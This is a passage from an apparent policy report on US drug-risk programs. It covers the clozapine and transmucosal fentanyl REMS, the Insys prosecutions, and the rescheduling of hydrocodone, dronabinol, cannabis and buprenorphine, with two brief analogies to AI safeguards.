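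In 2021 the manufacturers changed contractors and found duplicate and incomplete records in the old database. Every doctor, pharmacy and patient had to register again. According to CPMG (2024), the manufacturers' group, the new system opened on November 15, and the FDA suspended enforcement four days later, after technical problems again interrupted treatment. Pharmacies could then dispense clozapine without authorization, and wholesalers could supply unregistered pharmacies. Isotretinoin's program had a similar failure the next month, but its patients still needed authorization numbers.

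The FDA never resumed enforcing the clozapine program's rules. By 2024, about 65 percent of outpatients were still taking part, although they were not legally required to.

The new system also produced false alarms. Users had to enter neutrophils per microliter, but many laboratories report them in thousands per microliter, so some users typed 8 when they meant 8,000. In the first year, the registry recorded 5,467 patients with apparent severe neutropenia, compared with 94 to 241 in earlier reporting periods. The manufacturers added a warning to the website in March 2022, but wrong reports kept reaching the FDA's database of adverse drug events. The agency later identified 2,512 reports that were probably errors.

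The registry was little better at recording patient outcomes. Between 2021 and 2024, doctors reported harm from neutropenia in 319 patients in one reporting period and 390 in the next, but the manufacturers learned the outcome for only seven of them.

### The FDA's studies

In September 2023 the FDA announced a full review of the program. The agency asked whether the drug's risk had changed since 1989, whether doctors now understood the risk, and whether they tested their patients. Besides the VA study, it commissioned research from Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and used its own Sentinel System, a network of insurance and health records.

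The Brigham researchers matched 16,873 patients who started clozapine with the same number who started olanzapine, using insurance claims. In the first six months, hospital stays with any diagnosis of neutropenia occurred at a rate of 5.9 per 1,000 patient-years on clozapine and 2.7 on olanzapine. For stays with neutropenia as the main diagnosis, the rates were 2.2 and 0.2. The rate ratio for these stays was 12, but there were so few of them that the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 94. The claims did not include blood counts and could miss patients who died before reaching a hospital. Sarpatwari, Mahesri and colleagues (2026) have since published this research as *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators*.

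A second Brigham analysis examined blood tests before and during 62,003 new courses of clozapine. Only 63 percent of the patients had a test in the month before they started. They should have had about four tests a month for the next six months, but the median was 2.1. Testing was closer to the schedule after that. The median was 1.6 a month in the second half of the first year, when two were due, and 1.1 in the second year, when one was due.

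The VA's patients had more tests. Among those who took clozapine for at least 91 days, 72 percent had 11 or more tests in that time, close to the recommended 13, and 14 percent had none on record. The VA may supervise patients more closely, which could also explain why it found fewer cases of severe neutropenia than some other studies.

The Sentinel researchers compared three periods. The first, from January 2010 to September 2015, covers the last years of the separate registries. The second runs to the end of 2019. The third runs to April 2023, by which time most of the rules had been suspended, first because of the pandemic and then because of the failed system change. Among patients who had not taken clozapine in the previous six months, the median number of tests per month early in treatment fell from 3.8 to 3.5 and then 3.1. In a broader group, the share with no test visible in the data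 in the first six months rose from 16 to 20 and then 22 percent.

This decline is what one would expect if enforcement had encouraged testing. But the pandemic kept people away from laboratories, and the mix of insurers in the data changed from period to period. The claims data also omit some tests, especially those done in hospitals that bill for a whole stay at once. Even in the first period, when pharmacists were supposed to see a test result before dispensing, about one patient in six appeared to have had no test. The FDA concluded that none of its studies could show how much the REMS contributed to testing.

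In a smaller Sentinel study, researchers found six cases of severe neutropenia among 2,223 courses of treatment with complete test results. Where earlier results were available, the neutrophil count had fallen beforehand, over a week or two in some patients and over months in others. A weekly test could therefore give warning in cases that a monthly test would miss.

Most of the evidence on doctors' knowledge came from people already in the program. In the manufacturers' 2024 survey, certified prescribers correctly answered 93 percent of the questions about the risk. They had passed a test on the subject to become certified, so this result is weak evidence of what doctors outside the program know. The FDA also found information about clozapine in treatment guidelines, common reference tools and psychiatrists' training exams. But when Singh and colleagues (2020) surveyed 164 psychiatry residents,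 only 18 percent felt very comfortable starting a patient on the drug.

### The advisory vote

Two FDA advisory committees met jointly on November 19, 2024. They voted 14 to 1 that the requirements "for the prescriber to document ANC results and the pharmacy to verify" them through the REMS were not "necessary to ensure safe use", according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024). They also voted 14 to 1 that the program's training for doctors and pharmacists was unnecessary.

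Neither question was about whether patients should have blood tests, and most members expected doctors to keep doing the tests the label recommends, as they already did for some cancer drugs and the mood stabilizer Depakote. Others thought some patients would go untested, but accepted this because a doctor could weigh a missed test against the danger of leaving schizophrenia untreated. Psychiatric News (2024) reported that Sascha Dublin, an epidemiologist on the panel, hoped for ways to support testing without "a punitive and technocratic approach".

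According to the FDA's minutes, the member who voted yes on the first question suggested that requirements could still be useful in the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest, if the system were simpler and pharmacists could make exceptions for patients who would otherwise go without the drug. This compromise would have removed most of the paperwork for long-term patients, but it would have needed a working system to certify pharmacies and check results, and the manufacturers had twice failed to launch one smoothly. The member who voted yes on the second question proposed a REMS that kept only the training, because clozapine is complicated to manage.

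### What ended and what stayed

On February 24, 2025, the FDA announced that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the REMS program (*Information on Clozapine*, 2025). It told the manufacturers to apply to end the program, which formally ended on June 13. Doctors no longer had to register themselves or their patients, or report test results. Pharmacists no longer had to check a patient's enrollment or neutrophil count before dispensing.

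The medical advice stayed the same. The label still has a boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, about severe neutropenia. It recommends a blood test before treatment, then weekly tests for six months, tests every two weeks for the next six months, and monthly tests after that. The FDA (2025) also added a Medication Guide explaining the risk to patients. Doctors and patients can now decide to delay or skip a test, and pharmacists do not have to refuse the drug if they do.

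Some doctors think the remaining schedule is too strict. *Clozapine Monitoring in the Post-REMS World* objects to monthly tests for life because most of the risk comes in the first 18 weeks. The European Medicines Agency has reduced testing after the first year. *Discontinuation of the Clozapine Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* cites a large study in which patients tested every three months after their first year were at no greater risk than those tested monthly.

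### Arguments for removal

Far fewer people take clozapine than could benefit from it. About 148,000 Americans filled an outpatient prescription for it in 2023, while an estimated 814,000 to 1.2 million had treatment-resistant schizophrenia. Among veterans with schizophrenia or a related disorder who had attempted suicide, 9 percent received the drug. About 5 percent of people with schizophrenia die by suicide, so better access to clozapine could plausibly prevent more deaths than neutropenia causes.

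But the REMS was only one reason for low use. Clozapine can also cause seizures, inflammation of the heart and dangerous bowel obstruction, and patients would need frequent blood tests with or without a registry. The number of outpatients taking clozapine fell from 142,000 in 2016 to 130,000 in 2020, then rose to 147,000 in 2023. Some of that rise may be due to the end of enforcement in 2021, and some to recovery from the pandemic. If the registry had been the main barrier, the increase would probably have been larger.

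The evidence is stronger that the program interrupted treatment for people already taking clozapine. Psychosis can return when someone stops the drug suddenly, and after a break the patient must restart at a low dose to avoid fainting or a dangerously slow heartbeat. In a survey of 196 physicians who prescribed clozapine, 60 percent reported frequent delays because of the required blood tests. Even so, 68 percent thought the benefits of the testing requirements outweighed the drawbacks. The survey did not include physicians who avoided prescribing clozapine because of the paperwork.

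In a correction to its briefing document, the FDA (2024) reported that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions that let pharmacists dispense it without meeting every requirement. The FDA also withdrew its original estimate that full enforcement could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. The 64,208 figure shows how often the normal process failed, but not how many patients would have gone untreated with clozapine had there been no exceptions.

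Psychiatric News (2025) reports that prescribers and patient groups told the committees of life-threatening interruptions in treatment. *Clozapine and Regulatory Inertia* reports that witnesses also described hospital stays and suicide attempts. These accounts show that the harm could be serious, but nobody knows how common it was. The FDA's studies counted blood tests and cases of neutropenia, but not relapses or suicides after missed doses.

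Several committee members also worried that the attention to neutropenia distracted doctors from clozapine's other dangers. Over about nine years, only 3 percent of US reports of deaths among clozapine patients mentioned neutropenia. Nearly half of the reports gave no information about the cause of death, so the true share of deaths involving neutropenia could be higher.

### Arguments against removal

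Diana Zuckerman, president of the nonprofit National Center for Health Research, opposed removing the registry. In *Testimony of Dr. Zuckerman at FDA Joint Advisory Committees Meeting* (2024), she argued that a label could not replace the program and that testing was essential early in treatment. The FDA's findings partly support her. The agency agreed that frequent tests save lives, and its studies found that doctors tested least reliably in the first six months, when patients most needed testing. In the Brigham data, more than a third of new patients had no recorded test in the month before treatment.

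However, the REMS had not closed these gaps, and for most of its history little effort was made to close them. The FDA observed few deaths even though many patients missed tests, which is reassuring about occasional lapses. But most patients in the studies still had some tests, so this does not show what would happen if many doctors stopped testing altogether. Committee members were also less sure about the knowledge of doctors outside psychiatry, and of nurse practitioners and physician assistants, whom the studies had not examined.

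Removing the registry also ended a national record of clozapine patients and their neutrophil counts. Such a record could show whether patients of certain doctors or in certain regions were missing tests, but this one omitted about a third of outpatients, contained thousands of false cases and almost never recorded what happened to people with neutropenia. The VA's ordinary medical records gave the FDA better evidence, but they cover mostly older men, so they are a poor substitute for national data on women and younger patients.

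### Evidence since the removal

Research on the effects is at an early stage. *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing* uses an interrupted time series, which compares the trend before a change with the trend after it. More prescriptions would suggest better access, but they would not show whether the new patients were getting blood tests. The Brigham hospitalization study appeared in 2026, but its data end in 2022, before the discontinuation.

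Comparing outcomes before and after February 2025 is also a weak test of the registry, because pharmacies had been free to ignore the program since November 2021. If little changed in 2025, the registry might have had little effect, or most of its effect might have disappeared when enforcement stopped.

A change in deaths would be especially hard to detect. Suppose 10,000 people start clozapine in a year, 0.8 percent of them develop severe neutropenia, and 3 percent of those die. That would be 80 cases and two or three deaths. If ending the program doubled the deaths to five, the increase could easily be due to chance. The VA adds only 250 to 300 new clozapine patients a year, so at its past rate, about one of them would develop severe neutropenia in the first year.

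Blood tests are much more common than deaths, so researchers could detect a change in testing sooner. They could repeat the Sentinel analysis with claims from after February 2025 to see whether new patients have fewer tests in their first six months.

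## Transmucosal fentanyl: unsafe use recorded but not stopped

Transmucosal immediate-release fentanyls (TIRFs) are opioid painkillers that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose, from a lozenge, tablet, film or spray. The FDA approved them for cancer patients who already take other opioids around the clock but still have breakthrough pain, which is severe pain that comes on suddenly and passes quickly. From 2012 a REMS was supposed to restrict the drugs to these patients, but the manufacturers' data later suggested that roughly half of the people who got them were not opioid-tolerant.

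### Why tolerance matters

Opioids slow breathing, but people who take them every day become tolerant and can survive a dose that might kill someone else. Fentanyl is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine, and TIRFs deliver it quickly. In a patient who is not tolerant, any dose could be fatal. Under the label, patients count as tolerant if they have taken at least 60 milligrams of oral morphine a day, or an equivalent dose of another opioid, for a week or longer.

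The first of these drugs for home use was Actiq, a raspberry-flavored lozenge on a stick. According to the FDA's 2018 briefing document, the agency refused to approve it in 1997, partly because the manufacturer had no adequate plan to protect children who might mistake it for candy. The FDA approved Actiq the next year with a safety program. In 2006 it approved a tablet called Fentora, which had its own safety program.

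These programs did not confine the drugs to the intended patients. By 2008 the FDA had reports of deaths among people treated for migraine and back pain. That year Cephalon, which sold both products, entered a criminal plea to resolve allegations that it had promoted Actiq for people without cancer or opioid tolerance, according to the consumer publication Worst Pills, Best Pills. Cephalon had also asked the FDA to approve Fentora for other kinds of chronic pain. The agency's advisers voted 17 to 3 against this and recommended that doctors and patients register before using the drugs.

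### What the program checked

The FDA approved a single REMS for the whole class in December 2011, and it began operating in March 2012. Doctors who prescribed TIRFs to outpatients had to complete training and enroll, and so did pharmacies. Wholesalers could supply only enrolled pharmacies. Each doctor and patient also signed an agreement about the risks.

When a pharmacist entered a prescription, the pharmacy's software sent it to the REMS database over the network that handles insurance claims. The database could reject the prescription if the doctor had not enrolled or the signed agreement was missing. However, new patients could get up to three prescriptions in their first ten working days before the agreement arrived. The database did not check whether the patient was taking another opioid, whereas iPLEDGE checked for a negative pregnancy test.

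At first, the doctor had to sign the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant." Manufacturers and some doctors complained that the requirement restricted clinical judgment. In November 2013 the FDA replaced the statement with one saying that the doctor understood which patients count as tolerant. A doctor could now sign truthfully and still prescribe the drug to someone who had never taken an opioid. The FDA later called this the most significant change to the program in its first six years, and said its effect on prescribing was unclear.

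### Good survey scores and unsafe prescriptions

The manufacturers had to assess the program after six months, after a year and then annually. Rollman, Heyward and colleagues obtained these assessments and the FDA's replies through a Freedom of Information Act request, and examined them in *Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (2019). The agency released 3,812 pages, some with redactions, and another 1,065 after the researchers appealed.

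Prescribers and pharmacists did well on most of the surveys in these reports. After one year, 87 percent of prescribers and 86 percent of pharmacists knew that TIRFs could fatally slow the breathing of patients who were not tolerant to opioids. After five years, the figures were 92 and 88 percent. The FDA and the manufacturers had agreed to treat 65 percent as adequate understanding.

But the manufacturers closed each survey after about 300 responses, when only about 6 percent of the prescribers they had contacted had answered. Those prescribers may have been unusually careful, or may have given the answers they thought the companies wanted.

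More worryingly, 34 percent of prescribers in the fourth-year survey said they gave TIRFs to opioid-tolerant patients for chronic pain unrelated to cancer. Doctors may legally prescribe a drug for an unapproved use, but the training materials included instructions not to use TIRFs this way. Many of the prescribers who did so explained that the drugs worked well or quickly, or that other medicines had failed. This suggests that some of them chose this use deliberately, and more training might not change that.

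The surveys could not show who was getting the drugs. The manufacturers had been looking for unsafe prescriptions in reports of side effects, which do not reliably record whether a patient was opioid-tolerant. In August 2015 the FDA asked them to check prescription records instead. Rollman and colleagues report that 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51 percent) had not had enough opioid medication to be considered tolerant in the week before they received a TIRF. The FDA's briefing document gives 42 percent for the same assessment. When the manufacturers analyzed each product separately a year later, the share ranged from 34.6 to 55.4 percent.

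Some of these patients may have been taking opioids missing from the records, such as drugs they paid for in cash. The FDA did not ask the manufacturers to validate their method until December 2017, two years after the first result.

| FDA review | Evidence in the manufacturers' latest assessment | FDA's response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2014 | 39 percent of surveyed prescribers used TIRFs for chronic noncancer pain | Asked the companies to track prescriptions to non-tolerant patients and to ask doctors for their reasons |
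| August 2015 | 37 percent did so; no adequate data on tolerance | Asked for an analysis of prescription records |
| November 2016 | About half of patients not tolerant | Asked for figures for each product and a meeting about prescribers' knowledge |
| December 2017 | 35 to 55 percent not tolerant, depending on the product | Concluded that the REMS was not meeting its overall goal; asked for validation and a study of harm |

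The manufacturers could warn, suspend or deactivate doctors who broke the rules, and they listed prescribing to a patient who was not opioid-tolerant as a violation. They relied on sources such as routine program reports and help-line calls to find these cases. From the second year to the fifth, they reported no such prescriptions and removed no doctors for inappropriate prescribing. Meanwhile, their analysis of prescription records pointed to thousands of cases.

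The FDA had set a passing mark for the surveys but no numerical target for reducing harm. A finding that half of patients were not opioid-tolerant therefore did not require the agency or the companies to block a prescription, investigate a doctor or change the program by a certain date. The FDA was free to ask for better data instead, and did so for years. The same problem could arise with AI if a developer counted jailbreaks without deciding how many would require it to restrict access.

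### The FDA's defense

Scott Gottlieb, then the FDA commissioner, partly defended the program when he announced stricter rules in March 2019. In *Statement from FDA Commissioner to Strengthen Requirements*, he said that many of its operations appeared to be working and that far fewer people were using the drugs. The estimated number of patients filling TIRF prescriptions at retail pharmacies fell from 14,400 in 2012 to 4,700 in 2017. But he acknowledged that the program was not fully achieving its public health purpose, and that doctors who knew the risks did not always prescribe accordingly.

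The REMS may not have caused much of the fall in use. Prescriptions were declining before it began, and doctors were becoming more cautious about opioids. The FDA's staff also could not tell how much of the decline was due to insurance coverage or the burden of the program. If some cancer patients lost a drug they needed, part of the decline was harmful.

*Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019), a study with FDA participation, provides better evidence for the program. It used Medicare prescription claims from 2010 to 2014. Before the REMS, about 30 percent of first TIRF prescriptions went to patients without known tolerance. When the program began, that share fell by 22.5 percent of its previous level, and it kept falling by about 2 percent a month. The study used a looser definition of tolerance than the manufacturers did.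 Patients qualified if their average dose had been high enough over any of several periods, from the previous week to the previous 90 days. This may be one reason the study found fewer unsafe prescriptions.

The REMS may therefore have reduced unsafe use but left much of it in place. It seems to have done less to restrict the drugs to people with cancer. Over the five years, 67 percent of the Medicare patients who received TIRFs had no cancer diagnosis on their claims that year. In the main analysis, these patients' share of prescriptions did not change significantly when the REMS began. Prescriptions for people with and without cancer both fell by about 27 percent at first, so the program initially affected the intended patients as much as the others.

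The FDA also said it did not know whether prescribing to non-tolerant patients had led to worse outcomes. The fourth-year assessment listed 291 deaths associated with TIRFs. About 43 percent of the patients who died were taking the drug for a cancer-related reason and 4 percent for an unapproved use, but for more than half the reason was unknown. Many people with advanced cancer die while taking strong painkillers, so the reports could not show how many deaths the drugs had caused. The FDA saw an increase in abuse per prescription after the REMS began, but later found that the figures were inflated.

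### The Insys prosecutions

Medicare prescriptions for TIRFs began rising again about a year after the REMS started, as sales of Subsys, a fentanyl spray made by Insys Therapeutics, grew. The company used sham speaking events to pay doctors to prescribe more Subsys, and at higher doses. *Founder and Former Chairman of the Board of Insys Therapeutics Sentenced*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, reports that founder John Kapoor insisted that the profits be double the amount spent on the doctors. Insys employees also pretended to work for the doctors and misled insurers about patients' diagnoses, for example by suggesting that the patients had cancer. A jury convicted Kapoor and four other executives of racketeering conspiracy in May 2019, and a judge later sentenced him to 66 months in prison. PBS's *Former Insys Therapeutics chairman sentenced for role in opioid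 scheme* reports that Insys agreed to pay $225 million to settle federal investigations and filed for bankruptcy. As a manufacturer, Insys had belonged to the industry group that ran the REMS, and that group was responsible for investigating doctors who broke the program's rules.

### Proof of tolerance

In December 2020 the FDA approved the changes Gottlieb had announced. Doctors now had to document the patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, according to the FDA's *Questions and Answers*. The pharmacist had to verify this before the system would authorize the drug, for instance by checking the state's prescription database or the pharmacy's own records, or by calling the doctor. The manufacturers also had to set up a patient registry to track overdoses, addiction and accidental exposure.

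The new rules took effect on March 29, 2021, more than five years after the manufacturers first reported that about half of patients might not be tolerant. Doctors and pharmacies had to train and enroll again.

The stricter program ran for about three and a half years before the manufacturers stopped making the drugs on September 30, 2024. By then fewer than 150 patients were taking them. The FDA said it had not asked the manufacturers to stop. One patient told Pain News Network, in *Cancer Patients Abandoned When Fentanyl Painkillers Discontinued*, that doctors avoided the drugs because of the REMS paperwork. The article also mentions that a few days' or weeks' supply could cost thousands of dollars and that insurance often did not cover it.

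The REMS stopped enrolling patients, doctors and pharmacies in 2024, but existing patients could continue treatment while supplies lasted. According to FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* page, the REMS formally remains in place as long as the drugs are approved, even if no company is selling them.

### The inspector general's findings

The Office of Inspector General at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), which audits the FDA, had warned about the agency's oversight of REMS before most of these events. Its 2013 report, *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data to Determine Whether REMS Improve Drug Safety*, covered programs approved from 2008 to 2011. Half of the manufacturers' assessments were incomplete, and less than 15 percent of the programs it reviewed had met their goals. The FDA had no reliable way to measure whether a REMS worked. It could ask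 manufacturers for specific evidence of effectiveness but could not require it.

*FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (HHS OIG, 2020) then examined the TIRF program and a second REMS, for extended-release and long-acting opioids, which are much more widely used. It concluded that poor data had made it hard for the FDA to tell whether either program was effective. Both programs relied largely on educating prescribers, which takes time and which a company's marketing can counteract.

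The second program was weaker because its training was voluntary. The manufacturers were supposed to have trained 192,000 prescribers by the fifth-year assessment but had trained only 88,316. They reported that prescribing and harm were falling, but the FDA found that both declines had begun before the program. The FDA took so long to review the third-year assessment that the manufacturers had only five weeks before the next one was due, and they used the same inadequate methods.

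In 2018 the FDA changed this program's goal from reducing addiction, overdose and death to educating prescribers and patients. The new goal is easier to measure, but the TIRF surveys had already shown that doctors could know the rules and still prescribe unsafely. HHS OIG recommended making the training mandatory. The FDA refused, saying this would require a restrictive system like the TIRF program but much larger, and could keep patients from getting pain treatment.

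The FDA can fine a manufacturer that violates a REMS, but as of September 2019 it had found no violations in either opioid program. It told HHS OIG that a program can miss its goals through no fault of the manufacturer, and that in such cases it would normally modify the program. HHS OIG asked the FDA to complete its reviews on time and to seek a simpler way to fine companies. The FDA agreed to the first request and said it would consider the second. In July 2025 a federal oversight website still listed all four recommendations in the HHS OIG report as open. One was to use the new TIRF registry to look for unsafe prescribing, but by then the manufacturers had stopped making the drugs.

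## Rescheduled drugs and removed prescriber licenses

A REMS covers one drug or a small family of drugs, but the schedules cover hundreds of substances, from heroin in Schedule I to some cough medicines in Schedule V. US officials have moved drugs to both stricter and looser schedules. Each move takes effect nationwide on one day, so researchers can compare outcomes before and after. They have made similar comparisons for two rules on treating opioid addiction that the government relaxed from 2020 on: the requirement for a special license to prescribe buprenorphine, and the limits on take-home methadone.

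### The eight factors

The U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances* lets the Attorney General move a drug between schedules, a power the Attorney General has delegated to the head of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA). The DEA must first ask the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) for a scientific and medical evaluation, most of which the FDA usually carries out. HHS's scientific and medical recommendations bind the DEA, and if HHS advises against controlling a drug at all, the DEA cannot control it. Hasse (2026), in *DEA Judge Freezes Cannabis Rescheduling Over a Report About Missing Paperwork*, reports that government auditors found the DEA agreed with HHS in all 84 cases that had reached a final decision.

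The law lists eight factors that officials must consider. The right-hand column is an interpretation, since the law itself does not sort them.

| Factor | What it mainly concerns |
|---|---|
| Actual or relative potential for abuse | Both the substance and observed abuse |
| Scientific evidence of its pharmacological effect | The substance |
| Current scientific knowledge about it | The substance |
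| History and current pattern of abuse | Observed abuse |
| Scope, duration and significance of abuse | Observed abuse |
| Risk to public health | Both |
| Tendency to cause psychological or physical dependence | The substance |
| Whether it is an immediate precursor of a controlled substance | The substance |

Officials can learn about a substance from chemistry, animal experiments and clinical trials before anyone sells it, but they can't observe its pattern of abuse until people have had the chance to abuse it. For a new drug, they therefore have to predict abuse from laboratory studies and experience with similar drugs.

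The law sets no weights or thresholds for the scheduling factors, which don't include the drug's benefit to patients or the burden of the controls. Medical use matters at a separate step, because Schedule I is for drugs with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. The law on REMS, by contrast, takes both benefit and burden into account.

### Hydrocodone: fewer tablets, more online sales

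Hydrocodone is an opioid painkiller that American doctors have mostly prescribed in tablets containing a second painkiller, usually acetaminophen. These combination products were among the most commonly prescribed drugs in the country. *More Restrictive DEA Scheduling of Hydrocodone Combination Products Substantially Reduced the Number* (Walley, 2016) reports that they were involved in more than 100,000 emergency department visits in 2011.

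Hydrocodone combination tablets were in Schedule III, so a doctor could authorize refills, even over the phone. The DEA asked HHS for a review, HHS recommended Schedule II, and the change took effect in October 2014. Patients then needed a new prescription each time they ran out.

Jones, Lurie and Throckmorton (2016) used a large national pharmacy database to compare the 12 months after hydrocodone was rescheduled with the 12 months before. Hydrocodone prescriptions fell by 22 percent and tablets by 16 percent, but prescriptions had already been falling slowly before the change. In an interview with the FDA, Lurie said that, after adjusting for that trend, there were 21 million fewer prescriptions (17 percent) and 905 million fewer tablets (13 percent) than expected.

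The new schedule very probably caused most of this drop. The drop began in the month of the change and was mostly in refills, which Schedule II prohibits. A gradual shift in doctors' attitudes would not have produced such a sudden fall in one kind of prescription. All three authors worked for HHS or the FDA, which had recommended the change, but the sales data came from pharmacies.

*Decline in opioid prescribing after federal rescheduling of hydrocodone products*, which covers 9.2 million people with commercial insurance, found a larger fall of 26 percent between June 2013 and June 2015. Its comparison starts 16 months before the rescheduling, so it includes some of the earlier decline.

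Some doctors switched patients to other drugs. Prescriptions for other opioid combination products rose by 4.9 percent, and tablets by 1.2 percent. Prescriptions for all opioids together fell by 14 million and tablets by 750 million, according to Lurie's adjusted figures. Other opioids therefore made up for about a third of the lost hydrocodone prescriptions and a sixth of the lost tablets.

The pharmacy data do not show who stopped getting the tablets. Some may have been selling them or taking them out of habit, and others may have been in pain with no easy way to see a doctor again. Lurie acknowledged that the study had not covered this, or abuse, addiction or overdose. The change was meant to reduce prescriptions, but the reduction is a benefit only if the people who lost access are better off without the drug.

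They could also buy opioids elsewhere. In *Effect of restricting the legal supply of prescription opioids*, Martin, Cunliffe and colleagues (2018) examined sales from October 2013 to July 2016 on 31 of the world's largest cryptomarkets, which are online markets for illegal goods that hide their users' identities. By July 2016, prescription opioids made up 13.7 percent of drug sales on the US part of these markets, compared with the 6.7 percent projected from the earlier trend.

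This study had better comparisons than the pharmacy study. Martin and colleagues also tracked sedatives, steroids, stimulants and illegal opioids such as heroin, and sales of prescription opioids in other countries. None of these showed a similar change, so general growth in online drug dealing cannot explain the result. But demand for prescription opioids could have grown in the United States for other reasons, such as state laws against overprescribing or the spread of illicit fentanyl. Martin and colleagues told The Pharmaceutical Journal that they could not rule out other causes.

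Purchases also shifted to stronger drugs. Fentanyl was the least purchased prescription opioid in the months before the change and the second most purchased by July 2016. Drug Policy Facts' *Tighter Prescribing Regulations Drive Illegal Sales* quotes the study's suggestion that some customers came for hydrocodone and then found more potent opioids on the same sites. This is a guess, because the study did not follow individual buyers. If it is right, the stricter schedule made some people's drug use more dangerous, much as strict safeguards on one AI model could push users to a rival with weaker ones.

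The size of the shift is uncertain. Martin and colleagues measured prescription opioids as a share of online sales, and a larger share of a small market could still amount to far fewer than 905 million tablets. The study also did not cover pills bought from friends or street dealers. Together, the two studies show that the change reduced the legal supply and probably moved some demand to illegal sellers, but they do not show whether it saved lives.

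### Dronabinol: a looser schedule for one product

Dronabinol is a synthetic form of THC, the main intoxicating compound in marijuana. Doctors prescribe Marinol, a capsule of dronabinol in sesame oil, for nausea from chemotherapy and for loss of appetite in people with AIDS. The DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (1998) proposed moving the capsule from Schedule II to Schedule III, and the agency published the final rule on July 2, 1999.

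By then doctors had prescribed Marinol for more than a decade, so officials could look at actual abuse as well as chemistry. Calhoun, Galloway and Smith (1998), in *Abuse Potential of Dronabinol*, reviewed the literature and questioned doctors and police. They found no street market for the drug and no sign that people were diverting it for sale. Most people who described its effects found them unpleasant. Pharmacist's Letter's *Marinol (dronabinol) from Schedule II to Schedule III* attributes the low potential for abuse to the capsule's slow onset, which prevents the quick high of smoked marijuana.

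This evidence had two weaknesses. Anyone who wanted THC could buy marijuana, which worked faster and did not require a prescription. Marinol was also under Schedule II for the whole period, and the tight controls may have helped to prevent abuse. Comparing abuse before and after July 1999 would have been a better test, but the case for rescheduling was based on evidence from the years before.

The DEA treated some dronabinol products as riskier than others. In 2016 the FDA approved Syndros, a liquid form of the drug, and the DEA put it in Schedule II (DEA, *Schedules of Controlled Substances*, 2017). Synthetic THC that is not in an approved product remains in Schedule I. The same molecule is therefore in three schedules, depending on the form in which people can get it.

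### Cannabis: a partial change with no results yet

HHS recommended in August 2023 that the DEA move marijuana from Schedule I to III. According to the FDA Law Blog, HHS found evidence of accepted medical use in state programs, under which more than 30,000 health care practitioners were authorized to recommend marijuana to over six million patients.

Millions of people were already using marijuana, so HHS had far more data on its abuse than officials had for dronabinol. DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2026) summarizes the findings. Of the federally illegal drugs HHS compared, marijuana was the most widely used. In a 2022 survey, half of nonmedical users took it on fewer than five days a month, but 30 percent took it on 20 days or more. Yet marijuana ranked at or near the bottom for overdose deaths, emergency visits and several other harms, even after HHS adjusted some of the measures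 for the number of users. Heroin, oxycodone and cocaine usually ranked near the top.

HHS acknowledged problems with this ranking. Different groups of people use each drug, and the order of harm changed from one database to another. The ranking also often didn't match the drugs' existing schedules, so a low rank did not indicate a particular schedule. HHS decided on Schedule III by weighing all the evidence. The law allows this approach, but it makes the decision easy to dispute.

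The Justice Department proposed the change in May 2024 and received over 43,500 public comments. A DEA judge paused the hearing process in January 2025. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order on marijuana research, and on April 23, 2026 the Justice Department announced two actions.

The first was an immediate but partial change. The department moved two categories to Schedule III: FDA-approved products containing marijuana, and marijuana covered by a state medical license. It relied on a provision that lets the Attorney General schedule a drug to meet treaty obligations without making the usual findings, instead of using the ordinary eight-factor procedure. The Acting Attorney General said he had still chosen the option closest to HHS's findings.

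The second action was a new hearing on moving the rest of marijuana to Schedule III. It began on June 29 before Derek Julius, the DEA's chief administrative law judge. The DEA argued for the looser schedule, and all seven outside participants it had selected opposed the change, according to MJBizDaily's *What can the cannabis industry expect from the DEA marijuana rescheduling hearings?* The judge can only make a recommendation, which the Justice Department can ignore, and there is no deadline for a decision.

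Julius paused the case on September 29 to consider whether to admit the auditors' report on the scheduling process. The two sides then filed their final briefs, and the judge's decision was still pending on November 6, according to Angell's *DEA And Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents File Final Briefs In Hearing* (2026). Opponents said that gaps in the government's process had damaged the case for rescheduling, and the DEA disagreed. The April order also faces several challenges in a federal appeals court, according to Ropes & Gray's *Clearing the Haze* (2026). In late November the DEA was contesting lawsuits from marijuana businesses over the new rules.

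The broader proposal does not appear to have become a final rule by early December 2026. Marijuana outside the two categories, including recreational marijuana sold in shops under state law, remains in Schedule I.

It is too early to know whether the April order has changed use or harm. Even with several years of data, its effect may be hard to find. Forty states had already legalized medical marijuana, so most patients who can buy it now could buy it before. The order's immediate changes mainly affected businesses, which can register with the DEA and deduct ordinary expenses on their federal taxes. If use rises, researchers will have to separate the effect of the order from that of new state laws and stronger products.

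### Buprenorphine: a license removed

Buprenorphine is an opioid that relieves withdrawal and craving in people addicted to heroin, fentanyl or painkillers. Its effect on breathing levels off as the dose rises, so an overdose is less likely to be fatal than with most opioids. Under a law passed in 2000, doctors needed a federal waiver, often called the X-waiver, to prescribe it for addiction. They had to take eight hours of training, and the government limited how many patients each of them could treat. To prescribe oxycodone for pain, a doctor needed only an ordinary DEA registration.

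The government removed the waiver requirement for prescribing buprenorphine in two steps. In April 2021 it dropped the training requirement for clinicians treating up to 30 patients, though they still had to apply. Then a law enacted on December 29, 2022 abolished the waiver and the patient limits, so anyone registered to prescribe Schedule III drugs could prescribe buprenorphine, subject to state law. Federal officials said this would increase the number of potential prescribers from about 130,000 to 1.8 million. The same law required nearly all DEA-registered clinicians to complete a one-time, eight-hour training on addiction, whether or not they intended to prescribe buprenorphine.

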